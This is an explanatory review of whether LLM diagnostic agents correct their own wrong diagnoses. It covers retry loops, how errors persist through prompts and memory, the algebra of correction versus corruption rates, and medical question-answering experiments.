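# Whether an LLM agent can correct its own wrong diagnosis: how errors carry over from one attempt to the next

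## How a diagnostic agent retries, and how a wrong diagnosis can survive

A diagnostic agent is a large language model (LLM) that works through a patient's case in a loop. The model only reads and writes text, so the software around it sends its questions to the patient and its orders to the laboratory, then returns the results, which the model can use to decide what to do next. Many agents also go over the same case several times. The model gives a diagnosis, writes a criticism of it, may collect more evidence, and answers again. Developers add these repeats in the hope that a later attempt will catch earlier mistakes. It may not, because a later attempt usually starts from text that the earlier one produced, including any wrong diagnosis.

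Loops of this kind go back to two papers. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds and without further training. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory. After a failed trial, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the prompt for the next trial includes the most recent reflections, usually one to three.

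### What each attempt hands to the next

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Microsoft, turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a benchmark of step-by-step diagnostic encounters. The agent starts with a two- or three-sentence summary of the case. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. At each step the agent can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis, but it can commit only once. A second model holds the full case file and releases a finding only when the agent asks for it, so the agent can miss decisive evidence by never requesting it.

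Throughout, the agent should work from a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the findings, weighed against one another. If a developer adds a self-critique and a second attempt, the text builds up roughly as follows.

| Step | What the model reads | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis | The case text | A leading diagnosis, usually with reasons |
| Self-critique | The case text and the diagnosis | A written judgement of the diagnosis |
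| Further questions or tests | Everything so far | The patient's answers, the test results |
| Revised diagnosis | Everything so far | A new diagnosis, or the old one again |
| Memory | The finished exchange | A summary or lesson for later use |

*Self-Refine* gives the exact rule for one such design. The next draft is

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

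where *M* is the model, *p*<sub>refine</sub> the instruction to improve the draft, *x* the original task, *y*<sub>0</sub> to *y*<sub>t</sub> the drafts so far and *fb*<sub>0</sub> to *fb*<sub>t</sub> the critiques of them. The double bars mean that the software joins the texts end to end. Madaan and colleagues keep the whole history in the prompt so that the model can learn from past mistakes and avoid repeating them. The same arrangement puts every past mistake in front of the model again.

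The critique step has less information, since it reads only the task *x* and the latest draft. Similarly, the critic's prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) contains the question, the proposed answer and a set of instructions. One instruction tells the critic to flag an error only if it can identify a specific mistake, and otherwise to write "No errors found." A fresh attempt that cannot see earlier answers would read only *x*.

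An agent can also keep memory across patients. In *Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent* (2026), the agent sees cases one after another, and each prompt combines the patient's profile, a list of candidate diseases and whatever the agent has stored from earlier cases. The prompt instructs the model not to let memory override the patient's own evidence, which is a sensible precaution because a wrong lesson from one patient would otherwise carry over to the next.

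### Four situations that go by one name

Papers use "self-correction" for at least four different situations, and a good deal of the disagreement about whether it works comes from mixing them.

In the simplest kind of retry, the model answers, reviews its answer against the same evidence, and answers again with the review in its prompt. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this intrinsic self-correction. No new information enters the prompt from outside, so any improvement has to come from knowledge the model already had but didn't use the first time.

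An agent that orders a blood test and then changes its diagnosis has new evidence, and its first diagnosis may well have been the best one available at the time. A rise in accuracy after the test shows that the test was informative and that the model read it properly, but it is weak evidence that the model can find a flaw in its own reasoning.

Some agents are told when their answer is wrong. When Shinn and colleagues tested their agent on HotpotQA, a set of questions answerable from Wikipedia, the software compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent the result between trials. Huang and colleagues used the same 100 questions to test how much this signal matters. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49% to 59% when the correct answers determined when to stop, but fell from 49% to 43% after two rounds when the model had to decide for itself. If the loop stops as soon as the answer is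 right, the model can never replace a right answer with a wrong one, and each wrong answer gets another guess. The sample is small and GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of the gap deserves little weight, but stopping at the correct answer gives any model this advantage. In a clinic, nobody has the correct answer to check the agent's diagnosis against while the patient is still in the room.

Finally, another model or a person may criticise the diagnosis. An outside critic can bring knowledge that the agent lacks, or point to a symptom that nobody has asked about. The critic can also be wrong, and the agent may then abandon a correct diagnosis. The content of the criticism also seems to matter. *CONFIRM* (2026) reports a neuroimaging comparison in which an agent revised 200 claims that a checking system had refused to support. In one arm the agent wrote its own critique of the verdict; in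 the other it received the system's explanation of why the claim had failed. On data kept back from the revision, 19% of the revised claims held up after the outside explanation and 5% after self-critique. The agent knew the verdict in both arms, so the difference lies in knowing the reason for it. These were research claims about brain scans, though, and the result may not carry over to a patient's diagnosis.

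A result from one of these situations is therefore weak evidence about the others. For example, a model that gains nothing from rereading a case may still respond well to a biopsy report, and a model that improves when software marks its answers wrong may leave a wrong diagnosis alone without that feedback. Most working agents combine several of these situations in one loop, so an overall gain in accuracy does not show which of them produced it, or how many right answers the loop changed to wrong ones.

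### A headache that would not go away

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of diagnostic conversations, illustrates the problem with two versions of a dialogue. The patient opens with "I've had this headache for about three weeks. It won't go away." The true diagnosis is giant cell arteritis (GCA), an inflammation of the arteries that mostly affects people over fifty. In one version, the examining model asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain on chewing, and changes in vision. The patient confirms these symptoms, and the model diagnoses GCA. In the other, the model immediately suspects migraine and asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history. It ends with a diagnosis of tension-type headache and misses GCA.

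The second model's questions were reasonable. Stress and screen use are worth asking about when someone has a headache, and GCA can look like migraine. *Giant Cell Arteritis Masquerading As Migraine* describes a 61-year-old man who had migraine-like headaches for a year before he received the correct diagnosis. But no answer to any of the model's questions could have distinguished GCA from the alternatives.

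Medicine has terms for this. Anchoring means giving a first impression too much weight when later evidence arrives, and premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough evidence. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* lists both among doctors' most frequent cognitive biases, along with confirmation bias, the neglect of evidence against an initial diagnosis. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* concludes instead that premature closure is a consequence of confidence in an early hypothesis, not a separate bias. In this randomised experiment, misleading information shortened the time students spent on a case only when the information came early.

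Chouayfati and colleagues make the terms measurable. Let *A* be the set of symptoms the agent asked about and *S*<sub>d</sub> the set of symptoms associated with disease *d*. The agent's recall for that disease is

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|A \cap S_d|}{|S_d|}$$

that is, the share of the relevant symptoms that its questions covered. In the failed dialogue no question maps to the symptoms of GCA, so recall for GCA is zero. The dialogue counts as anchored because all the questions belong to one wrong candidate. Premature closure means committing to a diagnosis before recall, weighted by how common each symptom is in the disease, has passed some minimum, and the paper concedes that no established clinical value for that minimum exists. The measure has an awkward side, too: an agent that pursues a single hypothesis which happens to be right behaves just as narrowly and gets the diagnosis.

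The two dialogues in *MTDiag* are constructed illustrations, and the paper does not test any models as examiners. The example shows what the failure looks like but not how common it is. Measured rates come from studies that release case information in rounds, such as *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026).

If the agent in the failed dialogue tries again by rereading the conversation, it finds a patient with a headache and answers about stress, screens and water, which fit tension-type headache fairly well. A good critic might still notice that nobody asked about vision or the jaw, but only by looking for what is missing. A critic allowed to flag only demonstrable errors would have nothing to flag. New evidence would help if the agent asked for the right kind, such as the patient's age, which a rheumatologist reading the transcript would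 probably ask about. Being told only that its answer was wrong would rule out tension-type headache but quite possibly send the agent back to migraine.

### Routes by which the error persists

The simplest way for a wrong diagnosis to survive is to stay in the prompt. Under the *Self-Refine* rule, the prompt for every later attempt includes "tension-type headache" and the model's reasons for that diagnosis, and the model writes its next answer as a continuation of that text.

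The critique may also approve the answer. On mathematics problems, Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances, and refinement barely changed the scores. They attribute this to reasoning that looks consistent on the surface, as it does in many wrong diagnoses. An approving critique also does some harm, because the software appends it to the prompt, so the prompt for the next attempt contains both the diagnosis and an endorsement of it.

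The agent's questions are a third way a wrong diagnosis can survive. An agent that has settled on migraine asks about migraine, and the replies make the record look more and more like a migraine case. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study of doctors, describes the same pattern in clinicians, who may anchor on a first impression and then spend their time selectively collecting information that reinforces it. This is more likely when information arrives in sequence.

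Nori and colleagues report a case in which a model gathered new evidence without correcting its mistake. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model fixated on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached a wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. When prompted to play a panel of doctors, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted swallowing it, and the model reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795. This is a single case that the researchers picked by hand.

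Lastly, memory can store the error as fact, or store a fact that later becomes outdated. In *MedCache* (2026), three memory systems gave a patient's clotting time as 102.8 seconds when the current value was 38.6. The higher figure was a real result from earlier in the same hospital stay, but a later test had replaced it.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, tested the memory route and the question route separately. They planted a false statement in the third turn of a 15-turn conversation and let it enter the model's stored memory, the user's next question, both, or neither. One turn later, in one of the two models they tested, this had raised the share of ordinary replies containing the error by 58 percentage points. The rise was 94 points when the model was asked directly about the fact, so an error can drop out of the conversation while remaining in the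 system. Restoring only the conversation then removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, restoring only the memory removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. The models were small, and the conversations dealt with matters such as plans and preferences. A more important limitation is that a simulated user wrote the next question. A diagnostic agent writes its own questions, so the question route plausibly matters more there.

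Errors in memory are also hard to trace, even when a model has feedback that its answer was wrong. *MemDoctor* (2026) collected 247 wrong answers caused by faults the experimenters had planted in an agent's memory system, and asked the model to locate the cause. Without feedback, the model labeled a third of the wrong answers correct. With feedback that the answer was wrong, it named the answering step as the cause in about 60% of its verdicts in rounds two to four. Memory writing became its most frequent explanation only in the fifth round. A diagnostic agent that made the same mistake would keep revising its reasoning about a patient while the false entry stayed in memory.

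### What the miss costs the patient

GCA can cut off the blood supply to the eye. In *Diagnostic delay in patients with giant cell arteritis*, van Nieuwland, Colin and colleagues (2023) note that complications such as stroke and permanent loss of vision can arise within days, and that timely treatment with glucocorticoids (steroid drugs) can prevent them. In *Diagnostic delay for giant cell arteritis*, Prior, Ranjbar and colleagues (2017) report that up to 15–20% of patients lose vision before treatment, and that vision loss is very rare after the first week or two of treatment. At the Dutch clinic that van Nieuwland and colleagues studied, patients whose disease was confined to the head started treatment a median of 21 days after their first symptom. The *MTDiag* patient has also had a headache for three weeks, but goes home with the wrong diagnosis.

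*Jaw claudication without headache* (Khan and Khalid, 2026) describes a case, with no AI involved, in which a patient received a plausible but wrong explanation at each visit. An 82-year-old man saw his family doctor with jaw pain on chewing, and the doctor suspected cancer of the head or neck. When his sight began to fail, this was attributed to cataracts and existing damage to the retina. He then went to an emergency department with foggy vision, where staff took no blood test for inflammation and discharged him with an eye appointment for the next day. That appointment would have corrected the diagnosis, but he woke up blind in both eyes a few hours before it. Steroids did not restore his sight, and only about 4% of patients with such loss recover useful vision.

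Chouayfati and colleagues class the missed headache as a delay of care, the middle of their three tiers of harm, between recommending a treatment that is dangerous for the patient's actual condition and omitting critical advice. For an agent that retries, a diagnosis is best called high-stakes when acting on a wrong one can do permanent harm before the next real chance to correct it. A wrong first guess may do no harm if the agent overturns it within the same conversation. Most benchmarks would also count a correction at a follow-up a week later as a successful self-correction, but by then the patient could be blind.

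Suspecting GCA in every headache would not solve the problem. Of the 205 patients whom doctors referred to the Dutch clinic with suspected GCA, 144 did not have it, and the steroids have serious side effects. A second attempt that changes a correct diagnosis of tension-type headache to GCA can therefore injure a patient too.

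## Theory: when repeated revision raises accuracy and when it lowers it

A revised diagnosis can be better or worse than the one it replaces, but an accuracy score shows only the net effect. If a second attempt corrects ten wrong diagnoses and makes ten correct ones wrong, the score does not change, even though twenty patients now have a different diagnosis. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, therefore recommends grading every case before and after each step of an LLM system and counting corrections and new errors separately. Those counts can then be used to work out, with simple algebra, when a retry is worth making.

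### One round of revision

Let *p* be the share of cases that the agent has right before it revises. The correction rate *c* is the share of wrong diagnoses that the revision makes right, and the corruption rate γ is the share of right diagnoses that it makes wrong. Wrong cases make up 1 − *p* of the total, so corrections add (1 − *p*)*c* to accuracy. Right cases make up *p*, so corruptions subtract *p*γ. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the accuracy afterwards, then

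$$p_1 - p = (1-p)c - p\gamma$$

This is bookkeeping and assumes nothing about how language models behave. It holds exactly for any set of cases that someone has marked both before and after. Revision helps when the right-hand side is positive, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives the break-even condition:

$$c > \gamma \, \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number of right cases for every wrong one. It is 1 when the agent starts at 50%, 3 at 75%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. An agent that is right 95% of the time and corrupts 5% of its right answers would have to correct 95% of its mistakes to keep its accuracy from falling. If it corrupted more than one in 19 of its right answers, its accuracy would fall even if it corrected every mistake. Liu and Meng (2026) derived the same condition independently.

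Suppose an agent diagnoses 100 patients with initial accuracy *p* = 0.90, correction rate *c* = 0.20 and corruption rate γ = 0.05. On average, revision corrects two of the ten wrong diagnoses and corrupts 4.5 of the 90 right ones. Accuracy falls to 87.5%, even though the agent is four times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to corrupt a right one. It would need a correction rate of 45% to break even.

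A gain on a hard benchmark is therefore poor evidence for using the same loop on patients who are easier to diagnose. A retry that helps an agent with 50% initial accuracy may well harm one with 95%, even if both correct wrong answers and abandon right ones at the same rates. The rates may also differ. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which resist self-correction. A stronger model needs a higher correction rate to break even, and if this hypothesis is right, it is likely to have a lower one.

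The correction rate is also hard to measure in a good agent, because such an agent makes few mistakes. If revision corrects two of ten wrong diagnoses, the 95% confidence interval for *c* runs from about 3% to 56%. That range includes the break-even value of 45%, so a test on 100 patients could not show whether this correction rate is high enough. Published totals are even less informative. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 school mathematics problems, the number right fell from 191 to 183. Reitich points out that the review must have corrupted at least eight right answers, but could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of the wrong ones.

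Reitich's experiments show how much the two rates can differ for one pair of models. The openly available models Llama 3.2 and Mistral each attempted 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again after reading the other's worked solution.

| | Right alone | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, reading Mistral's solutions | 83.8% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 67.4% |
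| Mistral, reading Llama 3.2's solutions | 34.6% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 85.2% |

Llama lost 114 right answers and had only 81 wrong ones to correct, so its score would have fallen even if it had corrected them all. The closest medical equivalent is a good diagnostic model that reads a weaker model's opinion before answering again.

### Many rounds

Suppose now that the agent revises repeatedly and that *c* and γ stay the same. The right diagnoses after the next round are the right ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the agent corrected:

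$$p_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)p_t + c(1-p_t) = c + (1-c-\gamma)p_t$$

Accuracy stops moving when corrections and corruptions balance, that is, when (1 − *p*)*c* = *p*γ. Solving for *p* gives the limit

$$L = \frac{c}{c+\gamma}$$

Subtracting *L* from both sides of the recurrence leaves *p*<sub>t+1</sub> − *L* = (1 − *c* − γ)(*p*<sub>t</sub> − *L*). The gap between accuracy and its limit therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − *c* − γ every round, and

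$$p_t = L + (1-c-\gamma)^t\,(p_0 - L)$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, published this result in a different notation:

$$Acc_t = Upp - \alpha^t (Upp - Acc_0), \qquad Upp = \frac{CS}{1-CL+CS}, \qquad \alpha = CL - CS$$

Their "confidence level" *CL* is the share of right answers that the model keeps, 1 − γ, and their "critique score" *CS* is *c*. Substituting these turns *Upp* into *c*/(*c* + γ) and α into 1 − *c* − γ. They call *Upp* an upper bound, which is a little misleading because accuracy can also fall to it from above. In their paper, the accuracy of Llama3-8B on school mathematics problems declined towards this limit round by round when the prompt was "Are you sure?"

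For the 100 patients, the limit is 0.20/0.25 = 80%, and the gap between accuracy and that limit shrinks by a quarter each round. Accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%, 85.6% and 84.2%, and continues towards 80%. An agent with the same rates that started at 60% would rise to 65% after one round and continue towards the same limit. The break-even condition therefore means that revision raises accuracy if the agent starts below its limit and lowers it if the agent starts above.

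The starting accuracy has no effect on the limit. Yang and colleagues tested this by supplying Llama3-8B with first answers of which 0%, 20% and so on up to 100% were right, and accuracy converged to the same value each time. For a diagnostic agent, this means that enough rounds of revision would erase the benefit of a good first diagnosis. Individual diagnoses also keep changing after accuracy levels off. At 80%, the loop in the example still corrects four patients' diagnoses and makes four others wrong every round, so whether a particular patient gets the right diagnosis depends partly on when the loop stops.

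*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics, that a long enough run ends with most solutions correct if correction is more likely than corruption. This is true, because *L* exceeds one half whenever *c* exceeds γ. On a very hard mathematics problem that a model usually fails, getting most solutions right is a large gain. But the agent in the example easily meets the condition and still loses ten right diagnoses in every hundred patients.

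If something outside the model stops the loop once the answer is right, then γ = 0, accuracy approaches 100%, and the share of wrong answers after *t* rounds is (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)<sup>t</sup>. Even with a correction rate of only 20%, ten wrong diagnoses would fall to about one after ten rounds. This explains why Huang and colleagues' agent did better when the correct answers determined when to stop.

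Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round, and the predicted curve closely matched the results of five actual rounds. They tested eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, reached the same formula and predicted the final accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks with an average error of 2.88 percentage points. They sensibly propose skipping revision on any question where the chance of a right first answer is already above the limit. To apply this rule, they tried to predict *c* and γ for each question, but the estimates were too unstable, so they used averages for the whole dataset instead. A clinic would have the same problem, since an average over many patients is little help in deciding whether to retry one patient's diagnosis.

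### Some wrong diagnoses never get corrected

For a single question, the rates are constant in Yang and colleagues' experiment because the model sees only its latest answer, so earlier rounds cannot influence the next one. An agent that keeps the whole history in its prompt, as in *Self-Refine*, does not meet this condition. For a whole dataset, the average rates must also stay constant. Yang and colleagues rely on measurements for this, which showed nearly constant rates in Llama3-8B. There is good reason to doubt that this holds in general, because revision tends to remove the easy errors first, and the average correction rate falls as the hard ones come to dominate.

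Suppose that the agent can never correct five of the ten wrong diagnoses in the example, perhaps because it never asks the question that would reveal the disease. For the average *c* to be 0.20, the other five must have a correction rate of 0.40. Suppose also that when the agent changes a right diagnosis to a wrong one, it has the same 0.40 chance of correcting it in each later round.

| Round | Of the 10 initially wrong, now right: constant rates | The same, if half are uncorrectable | Right out of all 100: constant rates | The same, if half are uncorrectable |
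|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 84.2 | 85.4 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 80.6 | 84.5 |
| Limit | 8.0 | 4.4 | 80.0 | 84.4 |

After one round, the two situations are indistinguishable. If the rates were constant, eight of the ten patients misdiagnosed at first would eventually have the right diagnosis, but the true figure is 4.4. Total accuracy still ends up higher than predicted, because the correct diagnoses that the agent changes to wrong ones are easier to recover than the original errors. High total accuracy can therefore hide the loop's failure to help many of the patients who were misdiagnosed at first. If the newly wrong diagnoses were hard to recover, accuracy could fall well below 80%.

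This kind of uneven difficulty does occur. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gave models up to 32 separate attempts at arithmetic problems. On one set of multiplication problems in base 7, the model R1-14B solved 14% at the first attempt and 84% within 32. If it had had a 14% chance of solving each problem at every attempt, it would have solved about 99%, so some of the problems must have been far harder for it than the average suggests.

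Errors were even more persistent in *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026). Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, got 81 of 200 trivia questions wrong. When a user asked it to answer again, it corrected none of them. Repeated asking had corrected one by the third turn, two by the fifth and three by the tenth. Starting a new chat corrected none, so the earlier answer in the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. When the user supplied the correct answer, the model changed its answer in 75–95% of cases, depending on the wording. Doctors could presumably correct an agent in the same way, but they wouldn't need the agent if they already knew the diagnosis.

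In the same experiment, the rates depended strongly on the prompt. After a neutral request to answer again, the model corrupted five of the 119 right answers. When the user said only "I think that's wrong", it corrected 12 of the 81 wrong answers (15%) but corrupted 71 of the right ones (60%), and accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. A prompt that makes a model more likely to change any answer, right or wrong, will raise the correction rate, so a higher correction rate is not a good sign on its own.

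Rates can also change with the number of rounds. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that open-ended answers improved in the first few iterations, but later iterations increasingly changed right answers to wrong ones. Wrong multiple-choice answers rarely changed. A multiple-choice benchmark may therefore understate how much an agent's free-text diagnosis will change.

Once a run has begun to repeat itself, its correction rate is much lower than average. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked 19 models to revise texts until they met exact requirements such as a word count, while software reported every remaining violation. Among drafts that still had the wrong length after four revisions, the odds of success in the next four rounds were about 5% as high for runs made up entirely of repeats as for runs with none, after adjustment for how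 far the draft was from its target. This is an association, and repetition may simply mark the harder tasks.

### Other patients, other prompts, longer chains

Developers would like to measure *c* and γ once and use them to predict a loop's accuracy on other problems. Reitich tested this with arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, estimating the rates on two samples and predicting accuracy on a third. When Mistral read Llama's solutions and the new sample had the same mix of levels, predictions from a single pair of average rates were off by only 0.8 percentage points. When the new sample contained just one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

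An agent tested on difficult journal cases and then installed in a general practice faces this change of mix. Separate rates for different kinds of patient would help, but only if someone knows which grouping matters. The problem generator supplied the levels in Reitich's arithmetic, but on ordinary school mathematics problems, features such as question length separated the groups only weakly. Age or presenting complaint may not do better in medicine, and each further division leaves fewer wrong diagnoses for estimating *c*.

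Predicting accuracy over a chain of steps adds another source of error. In Reitich's test, Mistral answered each problem, then answered again after reading Llama's solution. A third model, Qwen 2.5, checked the second answers and replaced those it judged wrong. Multiplying the rates of the two steps assumes that each step's effect depends only on whether the current answer is correct, not on how it was reached. Within a single sample, this was roughly true on average. But average rates from two samples overestimated final accuracy in the third by 12 points for systems of linear equations and 11 points for the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced these errors to about 2 and 6 points. A diagnostic loop with critiques, questions, test results and a memory has many more steps, so developers should measure the effect of the whole loop directly.

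Even for one revision step, the rates depend on what the prompt contains. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that it had written and that had passed their tests. It broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included helper material generated by Mistral, it broke 100 of the same 357. This shows that adding material to the prompt can do harm, but not whether the material would have helped the model fix failing programs, since every program worked to begin with.

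The order of the options also affects accuracy. In another of Reitich's tests, Qwen 2.5 chose among four candidate answers to each of 200 mathematics problems. It kept the original answer 79% of the time when that answer came first in the list, and 28% of the time when the list was shuffled. Where no alternative was better, shuffling cut accuracy from 72% to 59%. Where the original was wrong and a right alternative was available, shuffling raised accuracy from 46% to 64%, although there were only 28 such problems. A differential diagnosis is also an ordered list, so if diagnostic agents share this preference for the first entry, they will favor the leading diagnosis whether or not it is right.

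### Why repeated agreement is weak evidence

An agent that gives the same diagnosis again and again looks reliable. How much the agreement is worth depends on how likely the agent would have been to repeat itself if the diagnosis were wrong. Let *a* be the probability that a second attempt agrees with the first when the first is right, and *b* the probability that it agrees when the first is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

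$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If *a* and *b* are equal, agreement leaves the probability at *p*.

If an agent is right 70% of the time, an independent second attempt is also right 70% of the time, so *a* = 0.70. A diagnosis can be wrong in several ways, so suppose that the second attempt repeats a wrong first diagnosis with probability 0.10. Agreement between the two attempts then raises the probability that the diagnosis is right to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.03), or 94%. Agreement raises it much less if the second attempt reads the first diagnosis and copies it.

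| Second attempt | *a* | *b* | Probability that the agreed diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 0.70 | 0.10 | 94% |
| Copies half the time, otherwise independent | 0.85 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Copies 80% of the time, otherwise independent | 0.94 | 0.82 | 73% |
| Always copies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 70% |

The same calculation works with correction and corruption rates. If we assume for simplicity that every wrong diagnosis that changes becomes right, a revision leaves a right diagnosis unchanged with probability 1 − γ and a wrong one with probability 1 − *c*. For the 100 patients, one round without a change raises the probability that a diagnosis is right from 90% to only 91.4%. Five such rounds would raise it to 95.5% if the rates were constant, but to only 92.8% if half of the initial errors were uncorrectable, because those errors would never change.

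Fresh attempts are not fully independent either, since they come from the same model and share its gaps in knowledge. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) drew 15 further answers to each question a model had got wrong, and identified the questions on which all 15 repeated the mistake. For these questions *b* is effectively 1. Larger models made far fewer of the other errors, but consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. A standard detection method that treats disagreement between samples as a warning sign did no better than guessing on the consistent errors, and sometimes did worse. As models of this kind improve, checking for agreement will therefore miss a growing share of the errors that remain. Agreement from a different model should be stronger evidence that an answer is right. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of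 the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

### Counting harm instead of errors

Accuracy treats all wrong diagnoses alike, which no doctor would. Let *h*<sub>c</sub> be the average harm that a correction prevents and *h*<sub>γ</sub> the average harm that a corruption causes. Weighting each term of the identity gives

$$\text{change in harm} = p\gamma h_\gamma - (1-p)c\,h_c$$

and revision reduces harm when

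$$c > \gamma \, \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{h_\gamma}{h_c}$$

In the example, the loop makes 4.5 corruptions and two corrections, so it does more good than harm if the average correction prevents more than 2.25 times as much harm as the average corruption causes.

GCA, the disease behind the missed headache, illustrates how accuracy and harm can move in opposite directions. Suppose that missing it causes 10 units of harm and that an unnecessary course of steroids causes 1. If both corrections rescue patients with missed GCA and every corruption is a false alarm, the loop prevents 20 units of harm and causes 4.5, even though accuracy has dropped. Suppose another loop corrects two false alarms but changes one correct diagnosis of GCA to tension headache. Accuracy rises by one patient in a hundred, but harm rises by eight units. The ratio of ten to one is invented, and people could reasonably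 disagree about the real figure, but scoring by accuracy alone treats the two errors as equally harmful.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, show one way to obtain such weights. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 real consultation cases for the harm of taking a wrong action or leaving out a right one, and the scoring gives severe errors more weight. Following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026), which scores the two kinds of harm separately, also found more harm from omissions. Average omission scores for six models ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while the highest average for harmful advice was 0.61.

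Both benchmarks assess advice about what to do for a patient, so neither supplies values of *h*<sub>c</sub> and *h*<sub>γ</sub> for revised diagnoses. They do give another reason for a critic to check answers for omissions, and they make the shortage of wrong cases more serious. A test set of 100 patients might contain two or three missed emergencies, far too few to estimate how often revision corrects them, so evaluators would have to collect such cases deliberately.

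## Experiments in which a model rechecks its answer with no new evidence

In a 2023 test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly answered 191 of 200 school arithmetic problems. Its score fell to 183 after one unaided review of its answers and to 178 after a second. The first review changed between eight and 17 right answers to wrong ones, depending on how many of the nine original errors it corrected. When the software used an answer key to send back only the wrong answers, the score rose from 191 to 195, but a clinic has no such key.

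Rewording the request helped a little, but none of the three review prompts that Huang and colleagues tried on GPT-4 Turbo raised its accuracy. The model started at 91.5% on the same kind of problem and scored 88%, 90% or 91% after one review, depending on the prompt. The smallest loss came from a prompt that asked the model to verify its answer and explain.

Huang and colleagues also found that some published gains came from a poor first prompt. In one writing task from *Self-Refine*, the review prompt described the requirements more fully than the original prompt had, and scores rose from 44% to 67% after review. When they put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before review and 75.1% after. The same thing could easily happen in medicine if a developer mentions dangerous causes of headache only in the review prompt. The second diagnosis may well be better,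 but the first would probably have been just as good with the same reminder.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no earlier work in which a model successfully corrected itself using feedback from a prompted LLM, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

### A test on medical questions

Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, tested this kind of review on three sets of multiple-choice questions. MedQA comes from US medical licensing exams, HeadQA from Spanish specialist exams, and PubMedQA from abstracts of biomedical papers. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini first reasoned step by step and chose an answer. The researchers then prompted the same model to act as a critical reviewer and look for factual errors or flaws in the logic. If the model accepted its answer, the process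 ended. Otherwise it wrote new reasoning and a new answer, for up to ten reviews. If it had still not accepted an answer after ten reviews, the researchers also computed a majority vote over all its answers.

| Question set | GPT-4o, first answer | GPT-4o, after review | GPT-4o-mini, first answer | GPT-4o-mini, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 87.80% | 88.80% | 74.80% | 76.00% |
| HeadQA | 91.39% | 90.57% | 79.10% | 79.10% |
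| PubMedQA | 70.80% | 69.00% | 71.60% | 69.60% |

Accuracy rose in two of the six comparisons, fell in three and did not change in one. All the differences were small. GPT-4o's loss on HeadQA, for example, was two questions out of 244. More reviews did not produce more improvement. Accuracy usually settled after a few rounds, although GPT-4o-mini's score on MedQA kept moving up and down.

GPT-4o approved its first answer in more than 85% of cases on every question set. On PubMedQA, only 70.8% of its first answers were right. Even if it approved every right answer, it must also have approved wrong answers on at least 14% of the questions, or about half of its mistakes. Approval ended the loop, so no later round could correct these mistakes. Overall accuracy fell, so GPT-4o's revisions introduced more errors than they fixed.

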